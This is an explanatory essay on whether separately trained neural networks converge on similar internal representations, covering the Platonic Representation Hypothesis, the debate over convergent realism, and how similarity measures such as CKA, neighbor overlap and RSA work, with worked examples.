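# Representational convergence across neural networks as evidence for convergent realism

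## The question: do learners that agree have the world right?

Neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples, and most current artificial intelligence runs on them. Researchers who compare separately trained networks, often with different data and designs, have found that many of them arrange their inputs in similar ways internally, which they call representational convergence. Much of the early work dealt only with computer vision (Quanta Magazine, 2026). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to networks trained on text and proposed that the networks grow alike because they are all modelling the same world.

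This explanation resembles convergent realism, an older view in the philosophy of science which holds that science is getting closer to the truth. Huh and colleagues cite it as related to their hypothesis. The comparison raises an open question. If learners start out different and end up alike, is their agreement evidence that they have the world right?

### Networks, layers and representations

A neural network might sort photographs into a thousand categories, including "beagle", "timber wolf" and "fire engine". It receives each photograph as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. A small picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes 150,528 numbers. The network processes this list in a series of stages called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights and adds up the products in many different combinations. It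 then applies a simple rule to each sum, such as replacing negative sums with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces one score per category, and the network's answer is the category with the highest score.

The weights start out random, so the network's answers are no better than guesses. To train it, a program feeds in a photograph that a person has already labelled and measures how far the scores are from the right answer. The program then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase or decrease would shrink the error, and adjusts the weight accordingly. After millions of adjustments, the network can also classify photographs it was not trained on. Nobody specifies what the middle layers should compute, yet they tend to develop recognizable functions. In the usual description, given by Landau and Keren (2026) in *The Concept of Representation in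 ML*, early layers may come to detect edges, while later layers become sensitive to parts of objects and to larger structures in the scene.

A representation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a network computes at some layer for a given input. If the next-to-last layer of the classifier outputs 2,048 numbers, every photograph becomes a vector of that length, which can be pictured as a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. Huh and colleagues write the network up to that layer as a function *f* : 𝒳 → ℝⁿ, which assigns a vector of *n* numbers to each input in a domain 𝒳. In a well-trained classifier, the points for two photographs of beagles are usually close together, with a photograph of a wolf somewhat further away and one of a fire engine far from all three.

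A second classifier trained from a different random start will represent the same beagle with a vector that looks nothing like the first network's, because a given position in the vector has no fixed meaning across networks. The two vectors may not have the same number of entries. Both networks can still place beagles near each other, a wolf at a moderate distance from them, and a fire engine far away. Representational alignment is the degree to which two networks place the same inputs in similar relations to one another. Most claims that networks converge are claims about this alignment.

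The word "representation" means less here than it does in philosophy. Landau and Keren point out that engineers apply it to any internal encoding that a model can use. Philosophers of mind also want to know what makes an inner state *about* one thing rather than another. In Jerry Fodor's well-known version of the problem, a state occurs in an animal's brain whenever a dog is in view, and also when a horse is in view in poor light. The state could represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it could represent dogs-or-badly-lit-horses and never be mistaken. Knowing when the state occurs does not settle which is right. Alignment between networks does not settle it either, since two networks could align perfectly and both take the same horses for dogs.

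### Convergent realism and the miracle of success

Scientific theories describe many things that nobody can directly observe, such as electrons and fields. Realists think the success of these theories gives good reason to believe their claims about such things. *On the Current Status of the Issue of Scientific Realism* (Boyd, 1983) states the view as four theses. First, the theoretical terms of science should be read as attempts to refer to real things. Second, ordinary scientific evidence often confirms that theories are approximately true. Third, mature sciences progress largely by getting successively closer to the truth, with later theories building on the knowledge in earlier ones. Fourth, the reality that theories describe is largely independent of what anyone thinks about it.

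The American philosopher Hilary Putnam held much the same view. On his account, a term refers if something in the world roughly fits the theory's description, even if a good deal of the theory is wrong. Bohr's "electron" and Mendel's "gene" therefore refer, but "phlogiston", the substance chemists once thought burning things released, does not. Putnam also expected a new theory to contain the laws of its predecessor as a limiting case, as Einstein's mechanics contains Newton's as a good approximation for slow bodies and weak gravity.

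Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, combined these ideas into one position in order to attack it, and conceded that probably no one realist held all of it. The position holds that mature theories are typically roughly true, that newer theories are closer to the truth than older ones, that the central terms of these theories refer to things that exist, and that later theories preserve the relations and referents of earlier ones. It also holds that the success of science confirms these claims, because nothing else explains that success as well.

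That last claim is the no-miracles argument. Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". In *Putnam's no Miracles Argument*, Bastianelli reconstructs this as the claim that science could not succeed in explaining and predicting natural events unless its theories were about something real. The argument is an inference to the best explanation. According to Dieks in *The Probabilistic No-Miracle Argument*, a consensus is forming that the argument reassures realists but doesn't refute people who believe only what theories imply about observable things.

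Laudan's objection came from history. Nineteenth-century physicists explained reflection, refraction and polarization by an aether that carried light. Their theory even predicted a bright spot at the center of a disc's shadow, which experiments confirmed, but the aether does not exist. Laudan listed about a dozen such cases, including phlogiston and the caloric theory of heat, and concluded that a theory's success does not justify believing it is true.

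Hardin and Rosenberg (1982), in *In Defense of Convergent Realism*, offered realists two defenses. First, a theory might be approximately true even if its central terms fail to refer. They denied that anything quite like Mendel's gene exists, but thought his theory was close to the truth. Second, an old term might refer to whatever plays the role that the old theory gave it, so that "ether" had meant the electromagnetic field all along. Laudan (1984), in *Realism without the Real*, replied that realists who accept that a theory can succeed even if its entities don't exist can no longer infer from its success that they do. He also found reference by role too permissive, since Aristotle's "natural place" would then refer to gravitation. The defense does seem to preserve approximate truth by making it a weaker claim. A successful theory has got something right, but perhaps only its laws or the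 relations it describes, which is the part that structural realists defend.

### The argument from convergence

Applied to neural networks, the realist line of thought comes out as an argument in four steps:

1. Separately trained networks come to represent inputs alike, and more so as they improve.
2. The best explanation is the structure of the world, and not shared data, shared design or shared tasks.
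3. Humans track the same structure.
4. So the representation that the networks share is evidence of how the world is.

Huh and colleagues argue for the first two steps at length. They support the third by citing studies that find resemblances between networks, brains and human judgments of similarity. They do not set out step 4 as a separate inference, but their appeal to convergent realism, taken seriously, amounts to it.

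Step 1 is a matter of measurement, and much of the argument depends on its second half, that networks become more alike as they become more competent. If good and bad networks were equally alike, the likeness might come only from the way people build networks. A likeness that grows with competence suggests that something about doing the job well makes networks more similar. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues used the name "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's line about happy families, for the possibility that all well-performing networks represent the world in the same way. Huh and colleagues add that the shared representation reflects a statistical model of the underlying reality, roughly a model of which events occur and which occur together.

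*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends alignment between models as a fact but rejects the Platonic reading as unmotivated. It argues in part that representations cannot be converging to a probability distribution over events in the world, because such a distribution is not itself a representation. This objection looks easy to answer, since the endpoint Huh and colleagues propose is a representation *of* the distribution. But the larger objection stands, because step 1 does not explain why the networks agree.

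Step 2 addresses this question with an inference to the best explanation, which is only as good as its treatment of rival explanations. Suppose two classifiers learn from photo collections that contain many breeds of dog and few kinds of fish. Both will probably draw fine distinctions among dogs and coarse ones among fish, and their agreement will partly reflect what people tend to photograph. Similar designs could also produce agreement, since most researchers use a small number of network types and training methods. So could similar tasks, because two networks trained to name the main object in a picture may both learn to ignore the same backgrounds, whether or not the backgrounds matter for other purposes.

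Step 3 includes people because they are a different kind of learner. A child has a body, learns from far fewer labelled examples, and has a brain made of cells instead of chips. If people and networks still sort the world alike, the way engineers build networks is less likely to be the whole explanation. But the networks are not independent of people. People wrote the text, took the photographs and chose the labels that networks learn from, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often aim, openly or not, for systems that resemble human reasoning. The likeness between networks and people therefore has to be explained before it can support any conclusion.

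Step 4 has every weakness of the other three steps and adds one. It infers truth from agreement and success at the training tasks, and Laudan's cases show how that inference can fail. Physicists who believed in the aether agreed with one another and made correct predictions, but there is no aether. Landau and Keren allow that the hypothesis has a more modest reading, on which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data and the nature of that reality stays open. They think the reference to convergent realism makes the stronger reading hard to avoid, and that kernel alignment, the kind of similarity score used for most of the evidence, cannot support that reading because it does not fix what the representations are about. For convergent realism, Huh and colleagues cite Hardin and Rosenberg's reply to Laudan but not Laudan's paper.

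The two cases also involve different kinds of convergence. Convergent realism is mainly about successive theories, each of which keeps what was right in the one it replaced. The argument about networks is mainly about learners that exist side by side and need not inherit anything from each other. In principle, this could make networks better evidence than the history of physics, because a mistake passed from teacher to student cannot explain agreement between learners that have no common teacher. How far real networks meet that condition is an empirical question.

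The answer matters most to people who hope to extract knowledge from trained models. A network that predicts how molecules bind may have picked up regularities that no chemist has described, and a researcher might want to find them by inspecting the network. Others want to inspect models to check what knowledge and goals an AI system has. *An Ontology of Representations Limits of Universality*, a LessWrong essay that disputes the convergence claims, describes the hope they have encouraged, which is that researchers could interpret a model through concepts humans already share instead of translating between schemes with no common measure. If the four-step argument holds, the concepts of stronger models should stay translatable into human ones, and methods developed on today's models should work on their successors. Otherwise, those methods may not transfer, and a stronger model might divide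 up its inputs in ways that match no human concept. The researcher looking for new chemistry could then find only numbers that give accurate predictions. Even concepts that translate easily may be wrong, since a model that had merely absorbed human concepts from human data would be easy to interpret and would repeat human mistakes.

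## How the similarity of two networks is measured

The claim that separately trained networks represent inputs alike requires a measure of how similar two representations are. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) reports that common measures disagree even on whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. They disagree because each measure ignores some differences between representations and counts others.

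### Comparing relations instead of numbers

Comparing two networks' vectors entry by entry does not work, even when the vectors have the same length. Suppose a layer outputs (3, 5), and the next layer doubles the first number and adds the second to get 11. Another network's layer might output (5, 3), with the next layer's weights swapped to match, so that the result is also 11 even though the two vectors differ in every entry.

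Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that applying an invertible linear transformation to a layer's output and the inverse transformation to the next layer's weights does not change what the network computes. Such a transformation can reorder the entries, rotate the cloud of points, or stretch it more in some directions than in others.

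Researchers therefore first measure how similarly each network represents different inputs, then compare the two sets of similarities. Neuroscientists do the same when they compare brains with models. *Representational geometry* calls this the "representational dissimilarity trick", because researchers don't need to work out which brain cell corresponds to which unit of a model.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity score should ignore rotation and uniform scaling but register uneven stretching, because training treats the two differently, even though no invertible linear transformation changes what the network computes. If the starting weights favor no direction, rotating the data does not change the expected course of training. Stretching the data does, because training first fits the directions in which the inputs vary most, at least in simple linear networks. Networks with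 different random starts also tend to share their directions of greatest variation, which a score that ignored stretching would miss.

### The similarity matrix and CKA

Let *n* be the number of inputs and *p* the width of the layer, meaning how many numbers it outputs. Writing one input's vector on each row gives a table *X* with *n* rows and *p* columns. Subtracting each column's average then centers the cloud of points on zero. The similarity matrix is

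*K* = *XX*ᵀ, with entries *K*ᵢⱼ = ⟨*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. It is large when two inputs lie far from the center in the same direction, and negative when they lie on opposite sides. The matrix has *n* rows and *n* columns whatever the width of the layer, so a narrow network and a wide one give matrices of the same size.

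If *L* = *YY*ᵀ is the matrix for a second network, linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = Σᵢⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ *L*ᵢⱼ²) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In words, multiply the matching cells of the two tables, add up the products, and divide by the overall sizes of the tables. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 when one table is a multiple of the other.

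Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling a representation does not change CKA, nor does reordering its entries, but stretching it unevenly does. CKA weights each direction by how much the inputs vary along it, so two networks can differ along a direction with little variation and still score close to 1, even if their later layers rely on that direction. Kornblith and colleagues examined what two networks shared after training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. In the next-to-last layer, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of categories.

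CKA can also be low for networks that compute the same function. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that it can be arbitrarily close to zero for such networks. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a simple case, in which one of two identical representations gains many strong, random entries. If the original representation has *d* dimensions and CKA is computed over *n* inputs, CKA then cannot rise much above √(*d*/*n*), which is 0.1 for 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs. If the later layers ignore the added entries, the two networks still behave identically.

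### Neighbor overlap and RSA

Neighbor overlap discards most of the similarity matrix. For each input *i*, let *N*_X(*i*) be the set of the *k* other inputs nearest to it in the first network, and *N*_Y(*i*) the corresponding set in the second. Then

overlap(*X*, *Y*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*N*_X(*i*) ∩ *N*_Y(*i*)| / *k*

The mutual nearest-neighbor score is the share of its *k* nearest neighbors that an input keeps from one network to the other, averaged over all inputs. Any change that preserves each input's *k* neighbors, even very uneven stretching, does not affect the score. The score does not measure how far away the neighbors are, or anything about the inputs beyond them. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, add that it ignores the order of the neighbors and is ill-defined when ties make the set of neighbors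 ambiguous.

Huh and colleagues used neighbor overlap for their main results, with *k* = 10 and about 1,000 inputs. They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They argue that CKA is too strict, because the exact similarity a network assigns to an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. This is reasonable, but a trend is less convincing when researchers chose the measure after another had shown it only weakly. In their favor, they also report that most of the measures they tried ranked pairs of vision models in much the same order.

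Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience and uses every pair of inputs, but usually only their order. It starts from a table of dissimilarities, *D*ᵢⱼ = δ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), where δ is often one minus the correlation between the two vectors. The score is

RSA(*X*, *Y*) = ρ(*D*_X, *D*_Y)

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation over all pairs with *i* < *j*. Researchers rank the pairs from most to least alike in each network and correlate the two rankings. Any change that preserves the ranking leaves the score untouched, so RSA cannot tell whether the most distant pair is twice or a hundred times as far apart as the closest. Rotation is a complication. With ordinary distance it has no effect, but the correlation version first subtracts the average of each vector's own entries, and rotating the vectors changes that average.

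### Two examples with four inputs

Suppose two networks each give every input a single number, so that a representation of four inputs is four positions on a line. The inputs are a beagle, a wolf, a fire engine and an ambulance. Network A places them at (0, 1, 10, 11) and network B at (0, 1, 3, 4). In both networks, the two animals are each other's nearest neighbor, and so are the two vehicles. Neighbor overlap at *k* = 1 is therefore 4/4 = 1.

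When each network gives one number per input, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists. Subtracting the averages, 5.5 and 2, gives the centered positions *a* = (−5.5, −4.5, 4.5, 5.5) and *b* = (−2, −1, 1, 2).

- Σ*ab* = 11 + 4.5 + 4.5 + 11 = 31
- Σ*a*² = 30.25 + 20.25 + 20.25 + 30.25 = 101
- Σ*b*² = 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10
- CKA = 31² / (101 × 10) = 961/1,010 ≈ 0.95

The distance between animals and vehicles is nine times the distance within a group in network A, but only twice that distance in network B. This difference lowers CKA by about 0.05 and leaves neighbor overlap at 1. RSA, using ordinary distance, is also exactly 1, because the six pairs rank in the same order by distance in both networks.

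If a fox replaces the ambulance, the inputs are beagle, wolf, fox and fire engine. Network A places them at (0, 1, 3, 100) and network B at (0, 3, 1, 100), so the wolf and the fox have swapped places.

| Input | Position in A | Nearest in A | Position in B | Nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 0 | Wolf | 0 | Fox |
| Wolf | 1 | Beagle | 3 | Fox |
| Fox | 3 | Wolf | 1 | Beagle |
| Fire engine | 100 | Fox | 100 | Wolf |

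No input has the same nearest neighbor in both networks, so the overlap is 0/4 = 0. For CKA, we subtract the average position, which is 26 in both networks, to get the centered positions *a* = (−26, −25, −23, 74) and *b* = (−26, −23, −25, 74).

- Σ*ab* = 676 + 575 + 575 + 5,476 = 7,302
- Σ*a*² = Σ*b*² = 676 + 625 + 529 + 5,476 = 7,306
- CKA = (7,302 / 7,306)² ≈ 0.999

The fire engine accounts for 5,476 of the 7,302, and it shifts the average so much that the three animals all end up near −25. Without it, the same calculation on (0, 1, 3) and (0, 3, 1) gives a CKA of 0.02. RSA with the fire engine included is 0.71, between the two CKA values.

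Soares and colleagues designed the triplet index to limit the influence of such outliers. It is the share of statements of the form "A is closer to B than to C" that are either true in both networks or false in both. Here, that is 8 of the 12 possible statements, which gives 0.67.

### Canonical correlation and stitching

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of one network's entries and the weighted sum of the other's that correlate most strongly across the inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations or their squares.

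Invertible linear transformations don't change the CCA score, so CCA doesn't measure how much the inputs' representations vary in any direction. Kornblith and colleagues prove that this makes the score uninformative when the layer is at least as wide as the number of inputs, *n*. The *n* activation vectors, one for each input, are then usually linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. An invertible linear transformation can turn any such set of *n* vectors into any other, so a score that ignores these transformations treats all such representations as the same, whatever the networks learned.

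"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" reports a test of the scores on ten networks with the same design and different random starts. For each layer of one network, the test checked whether the most similar layer of another was the one in the same position. It was 99.3 percent of the time with linear CKA, and 1.4 and 10.6 percent of the time with two versions of CCA. The test assumes that layers in the same position should be the most similar, which is plausible for identical designs. It shows that CKA can find corresponding layers, but not that a CKA of, say, 0.8 means that two layers have most of their content in common.

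Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. An experimenter takes the early layers of network *f*, up to layer *k*, and the later layers of network *g*, and joins them with a small map *h*. Huh and colleagues write the hybrid as

*F* = *f*₁ ∘ ⋯ ∘ *f*ₖ ∘ *h* ∘ *g*ₖ₊₁ ∘ ⋯ ∘ *g*ₘ

where the layers run from left to right. The map is usually affine, meaning a linear transformation plus a constant shift. The experimenter trains *h* and measures how well the hybrid performs the task. If it does well, the representation in *f* contains what the later layers of *g* need, in a form that a simple map can reach.

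An invertible affine change to the representation in *f* does not, in principle, affect the result, because the trained map can undo it. Stitching also cannot detect anything in *f* that the later layers of *g* don't use. Two networks could group inputs quite differently and still stitch well, as long as the information needed for the task survives. The test is also one-way, since *f* may supply what *g* needs even if *g* does not supply what *f* needs. Stitching results are mainly evidence about whether networks share features and mechanisms.

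### What unrelated networks would score

These scores mean little unless we know what two unrelated networks would score. If two networks are unrelated, each of an input's *k* neighbors in the first has a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of being among its *k* neighbors in the second, where *n* is the number of inputs. The expected neighbor overlap is therefore *k*/(*n* − 1). With *k* = 10 and 1,024 inputs, this is about 1 percent, regardless of the networks' widths. In the four-input examples, it is a third.

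For a fixed number of inputs, the CKA score expected by chance rises with network width. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximate formula for random data, which reduces to *p*/(*p* + *n* + 1) when both networks have width *p* and are given *n* inputs. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated representations should score about 0.11 at a width of 128, 0.50 at 1,024 and 0.80 at 4,096. Long random vectors are almost perpendicular to one another, so both similarity matrices have large numbers on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and comparatively small ones elsewhere. This makes the matrices look alike. Bigger models tend to be wider, so their raw CKA could rise even if they had no more in common.

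Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with recordings of people's brain activity while they looked at the same pictures. For magnetic recordings (MEG), ordinary CKA was just as high after the team shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. A "debiased" version of CKA, which removes the contribution of the diagonal, correctly gave zero for the shuffled data. It also gave about zero for the real MEG data, and a small positive score for fMRI brain scans.

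Shuffling the inputs gives a chance level for any similarity score. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pair the inputs at random many times, compute the score each time, and set a threshold τ that random pairings exceed at most 5 percent of the time. For a score with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below the threshold. A raw CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25. They use the same approach to correct for the number of layers compared, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, and the highest score expected by chance rises with the number of layers. Researchers dispute how much of the reported convergence remains after these corrections.

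Scoring above chance is a weak test of similarity. Shuffling tests only whether two networks have anything in common, so two networks that registered only the brightness of a photograph would pass easily.

### Alike in what respect?

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the claim that networks converge is incomplete, and that the choice of score hides this. Convergence means that the networks' representations become equivalent, so the claim must specify which transformations merely redescribe the same representation. Mathematicians call such a set of transformations a group. If all invertible affine transformations count, the proof of Kornblith and colleagues makes convergence nearly trivial whenever the layers have at least as many neurons as the sample has inputs. If only shifts, rotations and reflections count, absolute distances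 must match across networks, which is generally impossible for models with different widths and training goals. Most existing tests lie in between and also allow uniform scaling, but Yao and colleagues complain that this choice comes from the scores researchers happened to use. They conclude that nobody can assess whether the Platonic representation hypothesis is true until someone specifies the equivalence.

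Yao and colleagues also deny that researchers can choose any equivalence they like. They argue that if a network's design allows a transformation that leaves its output unchanged, a claim about what the network computes has to treat the original and transformed versions as the same. At some points inside a language model, every invertible linear transformation meets this condition, so distances measured there depend on the particular set of weights. Kornblith and colleagues would reply that training favors some of these equivalent versions over others. Yao and colleagues accept that distances in a trained network are facts about that network, but they ask for evidence that the distances are stable across training runs before anyone draws a general conclusion from them.

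Huh and colleagues claim a stronger form of alignment than they measured. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks tests of alignment by strength, so that any pair that passes a stronger test also passes the weaker ones. In this ranking, the Platonic hypothesis amounts to agreement on all distances, the strongest test, but its main evidence comes from neighbor overlap, which is near the bottom. In the example with the beagle, wolf, fire engine and ambulance, the neighbors agreed perfectly but the distances did not, so neighbor overlap is not enough to establish the claim. Exact agreement on distances guarantees the same neighbors, but near-perfect CKA does not. In the example with the fox, CKA was 0.999 and no input kept its nearest neighbor.

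## The realist view: networks agree because they share one world

A photograph of an apple and the word "apple" have almost nothing in common as data. Huh and colleagues use this pair to explain why networks trained on images and networks trained on text might still come to agree. They write *Z* for the world, *X* for images and *Y* for text, and treat *X* and *Y* as projections of *Z*. They call their hypothesis "Platonic" after Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Phillip Isola, the senior author, says vision and language models align "because they're both shadows of the same world".

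The hypothesis builds on the Anna Karenina scenario, in which all successful networks represent the world in roughly the same way. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) contrast it with a "snowflakes" scenario, in which networks with different random starts, designs or training goals all perform well but have incompatible internal representations. If the Anna Karenina scenario is right, the early layers of one successful network should work inside another, and the early layers of a better network should improve a weaker one. Their stitching experiments with image classifiers supported both predictions. But networks could share a representation that is wrong, so Huh and colleagues also need evidence that the common representation comes from the world.

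As Quanta Magazine explains, networks trained on the same dataset might agree because they have all learned its quirks. Agreement between networks trained on different datasets is better evidence that they have learned something about the world, and agreement between image and text networks is better still. Huh and colleagues therefore compared vision networks not only with one another but also, in a second experiment, with language networks.

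### Seventy-eight vision models

In the vision experiment, Huh and colleagues tested whether more capable models are more alike. Of their 78 models, 17 were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. Another 60 were ResNets, an older design that slides small filters across the image. These were trained contrastively, which means they learned to recognize which inputs belong together. The last model was an untrained ResNet with random weights.

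They measured competence on the 19 classification tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark. For each task, they left the network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its representation. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80 percent of the best result among the 78 models. They then grouped the models by the number of tasks solved and measured neighbor overlap (*k* = 10) within each group on 1,000 images from Places-365, a collection of scene photographs.

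The models that solved more tasks had more similar representations than the weak models did. The test images did not come from the benchmark, so this similarity was not limited to the images used to score the models. However, most of the ResNets had each been trained on a different small or synthetic image collection, while the transformers had mostly been trained on large collections of ordinary photographs. The strongest models were therefore probably also more similar in design and training data, and the experiment can't separate these influences from competence.

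### Pictures and their captions

To compare models across modalities, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The score is again neighbor overlap with *k* = 10, this time between each picture's nearest pictures and its caption's nearest captions.

They measured each model's language ability by how well it predicted a sample of web text, scored as one minus bits per byte. Bits per byte is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of the text, so better predictors need fewer. Alignment with the vision models rose roughly linearly with language ability. Better vision models also aligned more closely with the language models.

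The scores were higher for CLIP, a vision model trained to match pictures with captions, but dropped after further training to sort pictures into ImageNet categories. This fits the view that broad training makes networks' representations more similar, while narrow training makes them less so.

The highest score was about 0.16, so a picture and its caption shared 1.6 of their ten neighbors on average. With unrelated networks, they would share about 0.1 neighbors. The models clearly had something in common, but most of the neighbors differed.

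The result depends partly on the method. A network produces a vector at every layer, and for a caption it produces one for each word or piece of a word. Huh and colleagues averaged the caption's vectors at each layer, compared the layers of the two networks in pairs and reported the highest score. When they used only the vector for the last piece of the caption, they found no strong alignment. The trend also became clearer as they compared fewer neighbors, so the growing agreement is mainly about which items are very similar.

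Language models that aligned better with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, also scored higher on tests of common sense and grade-school mathematics. Huh and colleagues expected this correlation if alignment reflects a more accurate picture of reality. But it adds little to the main result, because stronger language models do better on most tests, so anything that rises with general ability will correlate with mathematics scores.

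### Three pressures toward one solution

To explain why networks would converge, Huh and colleagues start from what training does. In simplified form, it searches for

*f*\* = argmin over *f* in 𝓕 of { average of 𝓛(*f*, *x*) over the training data + 𝓡(*f*) }

where 𝓕 is the set of functions the network could compute, 𝓛 is the error on input *x*, and 𝓡 is a penalty for complexity. They propose that all three parts of this search push networks together.

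The error term narrows the choice of representations when networks have to perform many tasks. A network that only has to tell animals from vehicles could rely on fur, wheels or the grass in the background. If it must also name the breed, judge the distance and describe the scene, far fewer representations will work. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins call this the contravariance principle, which holds that harder goals have fewer solutions. *Contravariance Theory* proves a version of it for networks that solve a sufficiently hard task with no more units than they need. Huh and colleagues argue that large datasets have the same effect, since every example adds a constraint. They also argue that predicting text amounts to performing many tasks at once.

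The second pressure comes from capacity, the size of 𝓕. Two small networks may be unable to compute the best solution and end up with different approximations. Two large ones can both get close to it, even if their designs differ. This assumes there is a single best solution, or at least that all the best solutions are alike.

Finally, deep networks tend to find simple fits to their training data, even without the regularization term 𝓡, although a large network could fit the same data in many complicated ways. Huh and colleagues think this bias grows stronger with size, which would keep large networks from diverging despite their extra capacity.

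These are plausible reasons for networks to agree, but not all of them would lead networks to the truth. Capacity helps a network reach the optimum of its training objective, whatever the objective is. A bias toward simplicity is a property of the learner, so if the simplest fit is wrong, networks with that bias will make the same mistake. Huh and colleagues reply that the laws of nature may themselves be simple, but this is an assumption about the world that cannot be confirmed from the networks. The pressure to solve many tasks is the strongest reason for realism, but only if the tasks depend on how the world is.

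### From co-occurrence to a shared similarity matrix

Huh and colleagues also propose an endpoint for the convergence. They describe an idealized world in which certain learners learn the same similarities between inputs whether they see images or text. They present these similarities as one candidate for the Platonic representation and accept that other assumptions could lead to different candidates.

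The world is a sequence of separate events, *z*₁, *z*₂, …, *z*_T. An observation function turns each event into data, such as a picture or a word. The function is deterministic, so the same event always gives the same data, and bijective, so different events never give the same data.

Let *P*(*a*) be how often observation *a* occurs overall, and let *P*_co(*a*, *b*) be the probability that a pair of observations from nearby moments consists of *a* and *b*. "Nearby" means no more than a fixed number of steps apart. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of *a* and *b* is

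PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ *P*_co(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) ]

It is zero if the two occur together as often as they would by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often.

A contrastive learner receives two kinds of pairs. Positive pairs come from nearby moments, with probability *P*_co(*a*, *b*). Negative pairs consist of two observations drawn independently, with probability *P*(*a*)*P*(*b*). The learner has to tell them apart using only the inner product of its two vectors, ⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩, as a score. If a share *q* of the training pairs are positive, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a particular pair is positive:

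odds = *q* *P*_co(*a*, *b*) / [(1 − *q*) *P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)]

The learner makes the smallest possible error when its score equals the logarithm of these odds. Taking the logarithm splits the expression into two parts:

⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩ = PMI(*a*, *b*) + *c*, where *c* = log [*q*/(1 − *q*)]

So the learner's similarity matrix is the table of PMI values plus a constant.

Many contrastive learners use a different objective, InfoNCE, which requires picking the true companion of *a* from a set of candidates. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) shows that the best score is proportional to the candidate's probability given *a*, divided by its overall probability. The logarithm of this score is again the PMI, up to an offset that could depend on *a*. Swapping *a* and *b* changes neither the inner product nor the PMI, so the offset must be the same for every *a*.

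The last step brings in the other modality. Because observations are one-to-one, two pictures occur together exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do the two corresponding words. Writing *x* for pictures and *y* for words,

⟨*f*_X(*x*ₐ), *f*_X(*x*_b)⟩ − *c*_X = PMI(*z*ₐ, *z*_b) = ⟨*f*_Y(*y*ₐ), *f*_Y(*y*_b)⟩ − *c*_Y

The two learners never see each other's data, but they reach the same similarities because both match the statistics of the events.

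For a small example, suppose the world has three events, red, orange and blue. The table gives the probability of each nearby pair.

| | Red | Orange | Blue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| **Orange** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| **Blue** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Using logarithms to base 2:

- PMI(red, orange) = log₂ [0.10 / (0.25 × 0.25)] = log₂ 1.6 ≈ 0.68
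- PMI(red, blue) = log₂ [0.05 / (0.25 × 0.50)] = log₂ 0.4 ≈ −1.32

Suppose that five of every nine training pairs are positive, so that *c* = log₂ (5/4) ≈ 0.32. The ideal scores are then 1 for red with orange, −1 for red with blue, and 1 for each color with itself. A learner can produce these scores by assigning one number to each color, 1 for red and orange and −1 for blue, and multiplying the numbers in each pair. A second learner that reads the words "red", "orange" and "blue" in the same sequence has the same ideal scores. It might assign −1, −1 and 1 instead, but the products, and therefore the similarities, are identical.

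In higher dimensions, two learners with the same similarity matrix can differ by a rotation or a reflection. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for real language models. They replaced one model's internal state for a word such as "Germany" with another model's state for "France", after a rotation and a single rescaling. The first model then gave the answer for France in a median of 41 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent when they used its own state for "France".

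The example also shows a limit of the endpoint. Red and orange are different events, but they receive the same number because they occur with other events in exactly the same pattern. A learner of this kind represents only how events occur together.
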